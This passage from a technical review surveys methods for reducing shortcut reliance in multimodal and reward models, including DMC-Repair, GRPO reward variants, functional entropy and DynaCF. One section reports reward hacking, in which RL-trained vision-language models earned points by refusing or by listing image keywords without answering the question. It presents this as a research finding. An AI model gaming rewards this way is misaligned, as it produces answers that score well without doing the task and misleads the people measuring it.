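where $s$ is an answer's average log-probability per token. Once the correct answer leads by 1, the loss is zero and the cell has no further influence. The training set had 6,176 cells from 2,036 pairs of recordings, and training took three to four hours on four graphics processors.

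### What the repair changed

Ma and Lin started from a version of Qwen2.5-Omni they had fine-tuned to write reasoning. Before measuring anything, they set aside a test set of 257 questions, each with its own group of recordings, and used it only once, after the models were final. On the 128 test questions about sound, the index fell 59.9%, from 0.559 to 0.224. All seven preregistered tests met their criteria.

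The change is smaller when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. On the conflict cells, the repair raised the share of answers that followed the sound by 13.7 percentage points, from 42.8% to about 56.5%. Chance is 50% on these yes/no questions, so the model followed the picture more often before the repair and the sound slightly more often after it.

The average image effect on the test set fell to less than a tenth of its original size, but effects in opposite directions on different questions can cancel out in an average. On a separate development set, the mean size of the image effect, ignoring direction, fell from 1.28 to 0.34, so the image still had some influence on individual questions.

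The repair did not seem to damage other abilities. On unaltered recordings in the development set, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 72.3% for questions about sound. It fell from 83.3% to 80.6% for questions about pictures, but with only 27 such questions, the difference could easily be chance. The index for questions about pictures moved closer to 1, because the sound now affected those answers less.

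MiniCPM-o-2.6 also improved after training on the same cells. Its index fell by about half, its image effect by about nine tenths, and its sound effect by about a fifth.

### Which parts of the training data mattered

If the argument about reweighting is right, more training on ordinary recordings won't fix the shortcut. Ma and Lin tested this by training on the two original cells of each pair without the swapped ones. The index fell about a third as much as with all the cells, so ordinary examples can shift the balance a little, but the model's written answers followed the sound no more often than before.

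They also tried three other ways of building the data. These runs used LoRA, a kind of training that uses fewer computing resources, leaving the original parameters fixed and adjusting a small set of added ones. The table shows how the models answered the 510 conflict cells in the test set about sound. "Unclear" means a program could not read the output as yes or no.

| Training data | Shortcut Index | Followed sound | Followed picture | Unclear |
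|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.56 | 42.8% | 56.6% | 0.6% |
| All four cells | 0.21 | 61.3% | 30.5% | 8.2% |
| Only one of the two swaps | 0.28 | 45.1% | 36.9% | 18.0% |
| Swaps labelled as mismatches | 0.42 | 33.6% | 29.9% | 36.5% |
| One modality removed | 0.40 | 43.8% | 41.6% | 14.6% |

Modality dropout, which removes one modality during training, is a common way to make a model use all its inputs. But a missing picture doesn't contradict the sound, so the model can keep the shortcut by following the picture when there is one and the sound when there isn't.

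The mismatch labels keep the conflicts, but the model learned from them to report that the picture and the sound didn't belong together, and did so in about a third of its answers to conflict cells. That skill is useful, but reporting a mismatch doesn't answer the question about the cello.

With only one of the two swaps, one of the two images always appears with the same answer, so the image still partly predicts the label. Badly formatted answers explain some of the poor result of the model trained on these data. When Ma and Lin excluded all unclear outputs, it followed the sound in 55.1% of cases, compared with 67.0% for the model trained on all four cells.

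### Results on other datasets

AVQA is a dataset about everyday sounds, with questions such as whether a given object is the main source of the sound. The repaired model was not trained on AVQA, but its image effect there was 62% smaller than the starting model's. Its accuracy on unaltered recordings rose from 68.3% to 82.2%, and in a smaller sample of 160 conflict cells, the share of its answers that followed the sound rose from 44.4% to 62.5%. This suggests the model learned something more general than how particular instruments look and sound.

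AVHBench tests whether models report hearing things they can only see, or seeing things they can only hear. On questions about whether a visible object is making a sound, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 67.7% after the repair and to about 73% after further reinforcement learning. This total gain of 11.3 points is the largest among the methods Ma and Lin compare, but their method also started lowest. The six other methods started between 67% and 77% and finished between 69% and 83%.

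The gain also came mostly from objects that were audible. Accuracy on these rose from 49.1% to 61.7% after the repair and to 75.4% after the reinforcement learning, while accuracy on silent objects fell by a few points. Answering from the picture goes wrong when an object is visible but silent. The AVHBench results therefore show that the model got better at detecting sounds, but they are weaker evidence about whether it stopped inferring sounds from pictures.

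### Questions the method can't use

DMC-Repair requires knowing which modality a question is about, but many ordinary questions, such as "What is happening here?", don't name one. The method also has no label for a swapped cell when a question needs both modalities, such as whether the cello in the video is always playing. Ma and Lin kept only the original recordings for these questions, so training included no conflict examples for them. The racket rule from visual question answering has a similar problem, because its answer depends on the question and the image together.

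The other requirement is that two recordings share a question but have different answers. This is common in MUSIC-AVQA, where the same few questions recur, but less common elsewhere. To build their tests, Ma and Lin needed at least two recordings where the answer was "yes" and two where it was "no" for each question. This ruled out 85% of the candidate questions in MUSIC-AVQA and 88% in AVQA. Training needs only one pair per question, so it would rule out fewer questions. However, free-form questions about unique videos would rarely form pairs.

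### Can a reward teach the model where to look?

Developers often train such models further with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer against the correct one. The usual algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A correct answer earns the same reward whether the model got it from the picture or the sound, so this training has the same problem as reweighting.

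Ma and Lin tried to solve this by changing the reward. They ran six versions of GRPO for 1,000 steps each, and four included a reward from a judge model that assessed how the trained model described its input. None removed the shortcut. Three of the judge rewards changed the index by −0.002 to +0.019, and the test of the fourth was too small to be conclusive. Ordinary GRPO changed it by +0.003. The repair changed it by −0.362 on the same development questions.

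One judge gave separate scores for describing the picture and the sound. The two scores counted equally, but the judge awarded the visual one about three times as often, so the reward favoured visual descriptions and increased the image effect. Two other designs hid the recording from the judge and tested whether the judge could reach the right answer from the description alone. A model that sees a cello and writes "a cello is playing" would usually pass this test without listening.

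Adding swapped cells to the reinforcement learning data changed the index by only −0.021. So conflict examples are necessary when the modalities otherwise always agree, but they aren't sufficient. The training method also matters, and supervising the answers directly worked far better here.

Ma and Lin considered rewarding responses whose final answer would change if the sound changed but not if the picture did. They dropped the idea after checking four responses to each of 179 prompts, because none would have earned the reward. Once the model had written its reasoning, its answer depended far more on that text than on the recording.

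The repair survived later reinforcement learning. After 8,274 steps of GRPO, the index on the test set was unchanged, and the rate at which written answers followed the sound rose another 9 points. The image effect grew on the development set, from a mean size of 0.34 to 0.51, but stayed well below its original 1.28. The order of training therefore seems to matter, since GRPO didn't remove the shortcut but could follow the repair without bringing it back.

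### Rewards that check for visual evidence

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* shows in more detail how a reward for using the image can go wrong. Four sizes of Qwen3-VL, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, were trained with three rewards to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones.

The first reward mainly scored whether the model refused. The second also counted how many words a response shared with a reference answer. The third added points for mentioning things in the image, using a prepared list of about 19 phrases per image, and deducted points for words found in neither the list nor the reference answer. A much larger model then judged how often the responses exploited the reward instead of doing the task.

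| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| With reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With reference answer and image keywords | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Awarding points for image keywords made reward hacking more common at every model size. A response can earn those points by listing objects without using them to answer the question.

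Larger models exploited the rewards less, but under the refusal reward, the 32-billion-parameter model still gave a worse response than before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of cases. This was partly because the reward gave 2 points for refusing an ambiguous question and 0.5 for answering it, whatever the image showed. Adding ambiguous questions to the data raised the smallest model's hacking rate to 48.1%.

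In a separate test on questions about charts, a large vision-language model checked whether each response was based on the image. This lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. The paper concludes that evidence rewards help when the check is reliable. That is plausible, but the comparison changes the task as well as the check. The same model also judged responses in the paper's evaluations, so some of the improvement may come from learning to produce responses that it rates highly.

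### Video models that stop using the video

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a shortcut that was weak at first. In video question answering, the competing modality is usually the question text. *Thinking with Deltas* (2026) reports that a model trained with GRPO kept nearly 94% of its performance when given only the text, although some of that may have come from guessing.

Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, measured the change in Qwen3-VL-8B during training, using 640 multiple-choice questions about the order of events in videos. Xu asked each question twice, once with the frames in order and once with them shuffled, and counted how often the answer stayed the same. A model that follows the order of events should often change its answer.

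For about the first 16 training steps, 75% to 78% of the answers stayed the same. This share then rose to about 91% within roughly a dozen steps, and a second run with a different random seed gave almost the same curve. The model already ignored much of the order at the start, and training made this worse.

Xu then added a penalty for answers that were correct and stayed the same after shuffling. The table gives the results after training levelled off. The last column is the accuracy minus the value in the column before it.

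| Penalty | Answer unchanged | Correct | Correct and unchanged | Correct and changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% | 78% | 4% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% | 47% | 14% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% | 38% | 17% |

The penalty made answers depend more on the order of the frames, but accuracy fell by 27 points. Xu argues that most of the lost accuracy had come from the shortcut. Another possible explanation is the reward. A correct answer in the required format scored 1 point and a wrong one scored 0.1. With a penalty of 1, an answer that stayed correct when the frames were shuffled scored 0, less than a wrong answer. Some questions can also be answered from a single frame, and the penalty applied to correct answers to those too.

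The timing of the penalty may also matter. Xu took the unpenalised model at three stages and trained it for 50 more steps with a penalty of 1. The share of unchanged answers ended at 60% when the penalty began before the sudden rise, but stayed between 78% and 88% when it began well after. But another run with the same penalty from the start still reached about 89% before falling to 67%, so an early penalty doesn't reliably prevent the shortcut. With one run per condition, it is hard to say how much timing contributed.

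In *Uncovering Shortcut Amplification in Video RLVR*, Liang, Ou and colleagues (2026) made conflict examples for a similar test by replacing the important part of each video with a generated clip that no longer supported the original answer, and adding "None of the above" as the new correct option. As GRPO training went on, the model increasingly chose the original answer. This is more direct evidence of a text shortcut than frame shuffling provides, because here the correct answer changes.

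They also measured how uncertain the model was about each word of the correct answer, with and without the video. The difference is the uncertainty that the video removes, and it shrank during training. This is weaker evidence, because the difference can shrink even if the video removes the same share of the uncertainty. In a made-up example, if the uncertainty fell from 1.0 to 0.5 without the video and from 0.6 to 0.3 with it, the difference would halve from 0.4 to 0.2, but the video would still remove 40% of the uncertainty.

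One remedy reweights individual words instead of whole examples. It shuffles a fifth of the video's frames and checks which words in the model's response become more or less likely. In correct responses, words that depend on the video get more weight. A second part of the method favours words that fit the model's own summary of what separated its right and wrong responses. The weights stay between 0.8 and 1.2.

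On Qwen3-VL-8B, average accuracy over six video benchmarks was 65.5% with GRPO and 68.7% with the new method. Without frame shuffling, the new method's average was 66.7%. The model also chose the outdated answers less often as training continued. Reweighting can work here because a question and its video don't always lead to the same answer, unlike the picture and sound of an instrument.

Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used this to filter training data in *Watch Before You Answer*. They took Video-R1-260K, a training set of about 263,000 questions on videos and images, and gave GPT-5-mini the questions and answer options without the visuals. GPT-5-mini answered 30.9% correctly. They discarded those questions and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the rest with GRPO. The table shows accuracy on benchmark questions that GPT-5-mini couldn't answer from text.

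| Frames shown per video | Before training | All questions | Filtered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 42.9% | 41.7% | 45.2% |
| 32 | 44.4% | 43.1% | 47.6% |
| 64 | 46.3% | 42.9% | 47.9% |

Training on all the questions made the model worse at questions that need the video, while training on 31% fewer questions made it better at them. The model trained on all the questions also did no better with 64 frames than with 32.

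The comparison is imperfect because the model in the "all questions" column is Video-R1, an existing model that had supervised training before the reinforcement learning. But a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with only supervised training scored 45.8% with 64 frames, close to the original model's 46.3%, so that step probably doesn't account for most of the drop. The filter is also imprecise. GPT-5-mini must have guessed some answers correctly, so Zhang and colleagues will have thrown away some questions that did need the video.

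## Can one method cover every modality without a separate proxy for each?

The remedies discussed so far require someone to decide which part of the input is suspect. A proxy has to receive the spurious cue without the intended evidence, and DMC-Repair requires knowing which modality each question is about. Other methods try to handle several modalities, or several kinds of cue, with one objective, and they differ mainly in how much users still have to specify in advance.

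### Making a classifier use every input

One idea is to require every modality to affect the prediction. Gat, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) made this a training objective in *Removing Bias in Multi-modal Classifiers*. They add random noise to one modality of a training example and measure how much the prediction changes. If noise in the image never changes the prediction, the model is ignoring the image.

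Let $f(z)$ be the cross-entropy between the model's prediction for the noisy input $z$ and its prediction for the original. The functional entropy of $f$ is

$$\mathrm{Ent}(f) = \mathbb{E}[f\log f] - \mathbb{E}[f]\,\log \mathbb{E}[f]$$

which is zero only if $f$ is constant, meaning that the noise makes no difference. This quantity is hard to estimate from samples, so Gat and colleagues use the functional Fisher information, which depends on how steeply $f$ changes. For noise in modality $i$, it is

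$$I_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2}{f}\right]$$

Half of this is an upper bound on the functional entropy, so raising it makes room for more entropy without guaranteeing it. The training loss adds the reciprocal for each modality to the usual classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_i \frac{1}{I_i}$$

Because the penalty uses reciprocals, the most neglected modality dominates it. If colour had an information value of 10 and shape had 0.1 (invented numbers), the sum would be 0.1 + 10 = 10.1. If both had 5, it would be 0.4.

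Gat and colleagues tested the penalty on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit has its own typical colour during training, but the test images are grey. An ordinary network got 41.1% of the test images right, and one trained with the penalty got 96.2%. The ordinary network had peaked at 98.3% earlier in training, before it came to rely on colour, so the penalty mainly prevented a later decline.

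However, a network can use every modality and still rely on the wrong evidence. The network trained with the penalty still used colour as well as shape. A network that uses both can pass the test on grey images, because they remove the colour cue without contradicting it. If it were shown a 7 in the usual colour of a 3, the colour would still count towards the wrong answer. The penalty doesn't favour shape over colour, because swapping the two modalities leaves the sum unchanged.

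The penalty would do harm on the cello question. The correct answer depends only on the sound, so the picture's information value should be close to zero and the reciprocal of that value very large. The unrepaired models that Ma and Lin tested were already at fault for giving the picture and the sound about equal influence.

The results on VQA-CP v2 are inconclusive. Adding the penalty to LMH raised accuracy from 52.1% to 54.6%, but most of the gain came from number questions (31.1% to 49.2%), one of the question types that models can get right on this benchmark by avoiding common training answers. Accuracy fell by about a percentage point on questions whose answer was neither a number nor yes or no.

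A test with photographs of dogs and cats is more encouraging, because there the cue contradicts the label. Gat and colleagues trained a network on bright dogs and dark cats and tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. The penalty raised accuracy from 79.2% to 94.7%, and from 65.5% to 88.1% when they swapped the training and test sets. But they treated each photograph as a single modality, so balancing modalities can't explain the gain. Perhaps a network that is sensitive to small changes in the pixels relies less on overall brightness, but the experiment doesn't test this.

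### Separating meaning from context

*Beyond Spurious Signals* (Wu, Huang and Wu, 2025) tries to find the suspect part of each modality automatically when detecting sarcasm and sentiment in posts with text and an image. In its sarcasm data, the word "weather" and pictures of ceramic mugs are unusually common in sarcastic posts.

A language model first picks out the parts of the text that carry its meaning, and the method replaces them with a placeholder. For the image, a vision-language model writes a neutral description, and its attention weights show which regions the description drew on. The rest of the text and image counts as context. This is a doubtful way to find the mug, because a neutral description would mention that kind of object.

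The simplest version of the method leaves the model unchanged and corrects its predictions:

$$\tilde p = p(\text{text, image}) - \alpha\,p(\text{image context}) - \beta\,p(\text{text context})$$

Suppose the full post gives "sarcastic" a probability of 0.6, the image context alone gives it 0.8, and the text context alone gives it 0.5. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, "sarcastic" scores −0.05 and "not sarcastic" scores 0.05, so the answer changes to "not sarcastic". Wu and colleagues choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ using validation data.

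Another version adds the contexts to the training data with the wrong label, $\bar y$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y \mid \text{text, image}) - \log p(\bar y \mid \text{image context}) - \log p(\bar y \mid \text{text context})$$

This works against the shortcut, but the labels aren't neutral. A model that learned them perfectly would treat a mug in the background as evidence against sarcasm.

The full system has three models: a general one with ordinary training, an expert trained against image context, and an expert trained against text context. A router decides which models to combine for each post. The table compares the system's accuracy on two openly available base models with that of earlier methods that correct only for text.

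| Method | Sarcasm, Qwen2-VL | Sarcasm, InternVL2.5 | Sentiment, Qwen2-VL | Sentiment, InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.74 | 85.76 | 69.79 | 71.02 |
| Text-only correction | 87.55 | 85.96 | 71.02 | 71.08 |
| Subtracting both contexts | 87.68 | 86.34 | 71.46 | 71.52 |
| Training on both contexts | 88.13 | 86.26 | 70.79 | 71.52 |
| Experts and router | 88.42 | 86.84 | 72.08 | 71.86 |

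The full system beats text-only correction by 0.8 to 1.1 points. On sarcasm with Qwen2-VL, the text expert alone improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 0.3 points, the image expert alone by 0.4, and the full system by 1.7. The text-only method also did notably poorly on posts where the image context was the problem. This suggests that correcting for text does little about visual cues, and that correcting for both is worthwhile.

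Part of the gain may come simply from combining several models, which often improves accuracy whatever their training. Wu and colleagues didn't compare their system with a combination of three ordinary models. The router also rarely used the experts. By the paper's criteria, 569 of the 2,409 sarcasm test posts needed correction, but the router sent 499 of these to the general model alone and chose the right experts for only 57.

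The larger problem is that the test posts come from the same sources as the training posts. The word "weather" presumably still correlates with sarcasm in the test posts, so a model that stopped using it might lose accuracy. The gains show that the system classifies these posts better, which is weak evidence that it relies less on shortcuts.

The method would also miss a multimodal shortcut such as the racket rule. It shows the model the text context without the image and the image context without the text, so a cue that depends on both never appears.

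### Letting training find the shortcut features

*Disentangling Bias by Modeling Intra- and Inter-modal Causal Attention* presents MMCI, which asks for no description of the context at all. It represents a video of someone giving an opinion as a network of words, frames and stretches of sound. Some links join items within a modality, such as neighbouring frames, and others join a word to the frame and sound that occur with it. The model learns to divide the weight of each link between a "causal" part and a "shortcut" part, using a loss with three terms:

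$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{causal}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}}$$

The causal term trains the causal part to predict the sentiment. The uniform term pushes the shortcut part to predict equal probabilities for all labels. The mixing term adds the shortcut features of other videos to the causal features of the current one and still requires the correct answer.

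This loss may not put spurious features in the shortcut part. In the training data, the word "also" tends to occur with positive sentiment. The causal term falls if the causal part uses the word, while the uniform term rises if the shortcut part uses it to predict the label. On data from a single source, the loss can therefore favour keeping "also" among the causal features. *Disentangling Bias by Modeling Intra- and Inter-modal Causal Attention* acknowledges that the uniform term can't guarantee a clean separation.

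The method still did well on an out-of-distribution version of CMU-MOSI, a standard sentiment dataset. It correctly classified 83.3% of the videos as positive or negative, compared with 79.9% for CLUE, an earlier method that uses an extra text model to remove the direct effect of the words. This 3.4-point gain over text-only debiasing is larger than the gains of Wu and colleagues, and the test was more suitable.

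Some of it may come from the language model inside MMCI. ITHP uses the same language model but has no mechanism against shortcuts, and it scored 81.3%. MMCI still led ITHP by 2.0 points on this test and 1.1 on the ordinary one, so its advantage over ITHP is smaller but grows when the data shift.

There is less evidence on visual and cross-modal cues, because the o.o.d. test mainly changes which words go with which sentiment. On the ordinary test, removing the links between modalities lowered the score by 0.6 points, while removing the separate treatment of links within each modality lowered it by 3.8. MMCI scored 87.9% with text alone and 89.3% with all three modalities. A test set that changed which backgrounds or clothes go with each sentiment would test whether the method handles those cues too.

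### Two methods from text reward models

DynaCF and PRISM bring the question back to preference pairs. Liu and colleagues designed DynaCF to find the pairs on which a reward model currently depends on surface features. A set of rules produces edited versions of the preferred response, for example without headings, repeated sentences or flattering phrases. Let $m$ be the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, and let $m_k$ be the same margin after edit $k$ of $K$. The pair's sensitivity and weight are

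$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(|m-m_k| + \mu\,\mathbf{1}[m_k<0]\Big), \qquad w = \max(0.1,\;1-s)$$

where $\mu$ is an extra penalty for edits after which the preferred response loses. If the margin is 2.0 and two edits change it to 1.9 and 1.5, the sensitivity is 0.3 and the pair gets a weight of 0.7. If the edits change it to 1.4 and 1.0, the weight is 0.2.

On the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs where surface cues are often misleading, DynaCF raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model from 41.3% to 50.0%. This is a large improvement, but 50% is no better than guessing. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.8% to 54.4%. When Liu and colleagues computed the sensitivities only once, before training, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 38.5%, so the weights have to be updated as the model learns.

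The formula shares a weakness with the Shortcut-Failure Coefficient. It applies the extra penalty whenever the edited margin is negative, even if the original margin was negative too. A conflict example that the model already gets wrong can therefore lose weight, even though the example could help correct the shortcut.

PRISM, by Ye and colleagues, uses a list of features in place of edits. Its theory describes shortcuts as transformations of a response, such as lengthening it, that should leave the reward unchanged. In practice, the method gives each response a number $\Phi_j$ for each listed feature $j$, and compares the two responses with a kernel, a measure of similarity:

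$$K = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\left(-\frac{(\Phi_j(a^+)-\Phi_j(a^-))^2}{\omega_j^2}\right)$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1, and $\omega_j$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The kernel is close to 1 if the responses are alike in length, tone and so on, and close to 0 if they differ greatly. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m-\lambda_1 K)\big] + \lambda_2\sum_j \mathrm{corr}(r,\Phi_j)^2$$

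The first term requires a larger margin when the responses have similar surface features, since a difference in quality must then explain the preference. Ye and colleagues keep $\lambda_1$ at or below 0.1, so this effect is small. For a pair with equal scores, it raises the gradient from 0.50 to at most 0.525. The second term penalises any correlation between the reward and a listed feature across a batch of responses, which discourages the shortcut more directly.

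With Llama-3 8B as the base model, PRISM scored 87.8% on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Its average on RM-Bench, 71.0%, was also the highest among the models compared. But on the hard part of RM-Bench it scored 46.9%, below several other models, the best of which scored 53.0%.

Someone has to list the features, and the method can't check whether each one is spurious. Simple rules measure length and variety of vocabulary, while GPT-4o rates sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. Helpfulness is an odd feature to include, because a reward model is normally supposed to reward it.

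A multimodal reward model would need features that link the image to the response, such as how often the object a response names appears on the kind of background in the picture. Adding features of the image alone to the list would not be enough, because a feature such as "the photograph is sunny" has the same value for both responses, as an image-only proxy does. Its part of the kernel is therefore always at its maximum, and the correlation penalty would not change which response scores higher.

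### What an image edit would have to preserve

Liu and colleagues haven't tested DynaCF on multimodal reward models. One could try it by editing the image and keeping both responses. Let $u(v,a)$ be the true quality of response $a$ to image $v$. Since DynaCF penalises any change in the margin, an edit that turns $v$ into $v'$ should satisfy

$$u(v',a^+) - u(v',a^-) = u(v,a^+) - u(v,a^-)$$

The edit may make both responses better or worse, provided that it affects them equally.

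Whether an edit meets this condition depends on the responses as well as the question. Suppose a picture shows a cow on grass, and the question is what animal it shows. If the responses are "a cow" and "a goat", replacing the grass with sand doesn't change which one is correct. If they are "a cow in a green field" and "a cow on a beach", the same edit reverses the correct preference. An edit could also add an object that the rejected response had hallucinated.

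So an image edit would have to preserve the object in question and every attribute, number, position and piece of writing that bears on either response. It also could not add anything that a response wrongly claims is there. DynaCF has a simple counterpart for text, which requires edits to answers about mathematics and code to keep every number.

Even a mirror image can break the condition. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) flips images horizontally to change the answer from "left" to "right". The same flip doesn't change the answer if the question is whether the animal in the image is a cow.

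Image editors also tend to change more than instructed. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) checks for this by outlining the region that should change, then requiring enough change inside it and little outside. For a background edit, the outline would have to exclude the animal and anything else the responses mention.

A reward model might also react to traces left by the editing software. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes a control in which the editor is not asked to change any content, and maps the differences that still appear. One could measure how much such an empty edit shifts the reward margin and compare that with the real edit's effect.

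*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) addresses the same problem by having an image model reproduce the unedited pictures, so that they share the look of the edited ones. The model is instructed to preserve the object's identity, the attribute or relation that determines the answer, the background, the lighting and the camera angle. An edit instruction for DynaCF could start from that list and leave out the suspected cue.

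Neutral edits alone would miss the text-only shortcuts that Li and colleagues tried to reduce. If a reward model ignores the image, its margin stays the same after every image edit. Its sensitivity is therefore zero, and the pair keeps its full weight unless the model's preference is wrong. Detecting these shortcuts would require edits that should change the preference.

*Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) makes edits of that kind for multiple-choice questions by changing one object or attribute so that a wrong option becomes the right one. Editing succeeded for 4,396 of 5,079 images at a total cost of about 643 yuan, so making many edits is affordable. It is probably harder to confirm that each edit changes the answer as intended and changes nothing else.

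### Which changes should leave the label alone?

These methods avoid training a separate proxy for each cue, or build the restricted input automatically, but they still rely on a judgement about which changes to the input matter.

| Method | What its users supply | Changes that should not affect the label |
|---|---|---|
| Functional entropy | A division of the input into modalities | None specified; every modality must matter |
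| Text and image experts | A model that separates meaning from context | Changes to the context |
| MMCI | The links within and between modalities | Exchanging learned shortcut features between examples |
| DynaCF | Editing rules and checks | The edits those rules allow |
| PRISM | A list of features | Changes in the listed features |

Functional entropy specifies the least about which changes are harmless, so it can't favour shape over colour. MMCI learns what is irrelevant during training, with no guarantee that it learns this correctly. The other methods rely on a person or another model to identify what is irrelevant, and the right answer depends on the task, as it did for the water behind a waterbird.

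## Does training against some shortcuts protect against others?

No list of irrelevant features is complete, so it matters how training against the listed ones affects a model's use of the others. The training might make the model less reliant on shortcuts in general, or it might leave the model relying on the unlisted ones. A 2023 study of image classifiers and a 2025 study of vision-language models seem to have opposite results.

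### Cars with two cues

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, argued that suppressing one shortcut strengthens others, as in the arcade game where a new mole pops up whenever the player hits one. (This is a different Li from the lead author of the reward-model paper.)

The task in their dataset, UrbanCars, is to classify a car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. Each image is a collage of a car in the middle, an urban or country scene behind it, and an object on the right, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background matches the car type in 95% of training images. The object also matches it in 95%, independently of the background. The training set has 8,000 images, according to the study's supplement. Both cues match the car in about 7,220 of them, only the object matches in 380, only the background matches in another 380, and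 neither matches in 20.

The table shows how many percentage points a model's accuracy falls below its in-distribution accuracy when one or both cues are misleading. DI trains a separate classifier for each value of a labelled cue. Both DI and Group DRO need the cue's value for every training image.

| Method | Cues labelled | In-distribution accuracy | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
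|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| DI | Background | 94.7% | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| DI | Object | 94.2% | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| DI | Both | 89.0% | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |

When given labels for only one cue, both methods nearly eliminate the loss from that cue but more than double the loss from the other. When given labels for both cues, they reduce all three losses.

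JTT, which reweights examples according to a first model's errors, needs no such labels for training. Its effect depended on how long the first model had trained. After one pass through the data, that model relied mostly on the background, and JTT cut the background loss to 8.1 points, while the object loss was 13.3. After two passes, the first model relied on the two cues about equally, and JTT cut the object loss to 5.3 but raised the background loss to 23.3.

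Some of these differences are too small to trust. The test set has 500 images, so each single-cue figure comes from only about 125 of them. *Sebra* (2025) reprints several of the results with their spread, which is about 5 points for the object loss under ordinary training. JTT's 13.3 is therefore not clearly worse than 11.2, but the rises to 27 or 36 are too large to be due to chance.

### A watermark on cardboard boxes

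Li, Evtimov and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. Many of its training images of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, apparently from the websites of carton factories. To test whether models use this shortcut, they put a similar transparent watermark on every validation image and called the result ImageNet-W. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and in one of their examples a watermarked goldfish was classified as a carton. CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions from the web, was less affected but was still more likely to recognise cartons when the watermark was present.

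The ImageNet evidence for the Whac-A-Mole effect is much weaker than the UrbanCars evidence. Training on images with altered textures reduced ResNet-50's dependence on texture. Across all classes, the accuracy lost to the watermark hardly changed (25.4 points before and 25.9 after). The watermark's boost to accuracy on cartons grew from 30 to 36 points, but ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so that increase amounts to three photographs.

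Their remedy, the last-layer ensemble, trains one classifier on unaltered images and one for each known shortcut on images with that cue altered, for example with a different background. The classifiers share one network that extracts features from the image. A further layer learns to recognise which alteration an image resembles and weights the classifiers accordingly. On UrbanCars, the losses fell to 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both.

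The ensemble requires someone to know in advance how many shortcuts there are, what they are, and how to alter each one. It doesn't need the cues labelled in every training image, but the UrbanCars experiments used labelled validation images to decide when to stop training. The ensemble therefore shows that one model can avoid several known shortcuts at once, but it offers no protection against a cue that nobody listed.

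### Why the other loss grows

The obvious reading of the UrbanCars table is that a model deprived of the object relies more on the background. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, gives a different explanation. In a simplified linear model, each cue has a strength $s$, and the classifier is right when

$$s_{\text{car}} + \sum_{\text{cues that fit}} s_j - \sum_{\text{cues that mislead}} s_j > 0$$

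The sums include only "uncovered" cues, which are those that training has not made useless by randomising them. In one version of the model, a cue that fits a proportion $\rho$ of the training images has strength $\ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$, which is about 2.9 when $\rho = 0.95$.

Suppose the car has a strength of 3, the background 4 and the object 2. These numbers are invented.

| Images | Before | After randomising the object |
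|---|---|---|
| Both cues fit | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Only the object misleads | 3 + 4 − 2 = 5 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Only the background misleads | 3 − 4 + 2 = 1 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| Both mislead | 3 − 4 − 2 = −3 | 3 − 4 = −1 |

Images in which only the background is misleading were classified correctly before and are now misclassified, although the background's strength stays at 4. The car outweighed the background only with the object's contribution, which is now gone. The worst total still improves from −3 to −1, and Alavi proves that covering another cue never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model.

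The older UrbanCars results fit this account fairly well. If a method removes the object's influence, a misleading background should cause the same loss whatever the object is. With object labels, DI loses 36.1 points when only the background is misleading and 35.8 when both cues are. Group DRO loses 31.4 and 54.9 points, so its classifier evidently still used the object. It lost only half a point when the object alone was misleading because the background compensated. A small loss when one cue is misleading is therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped using it.

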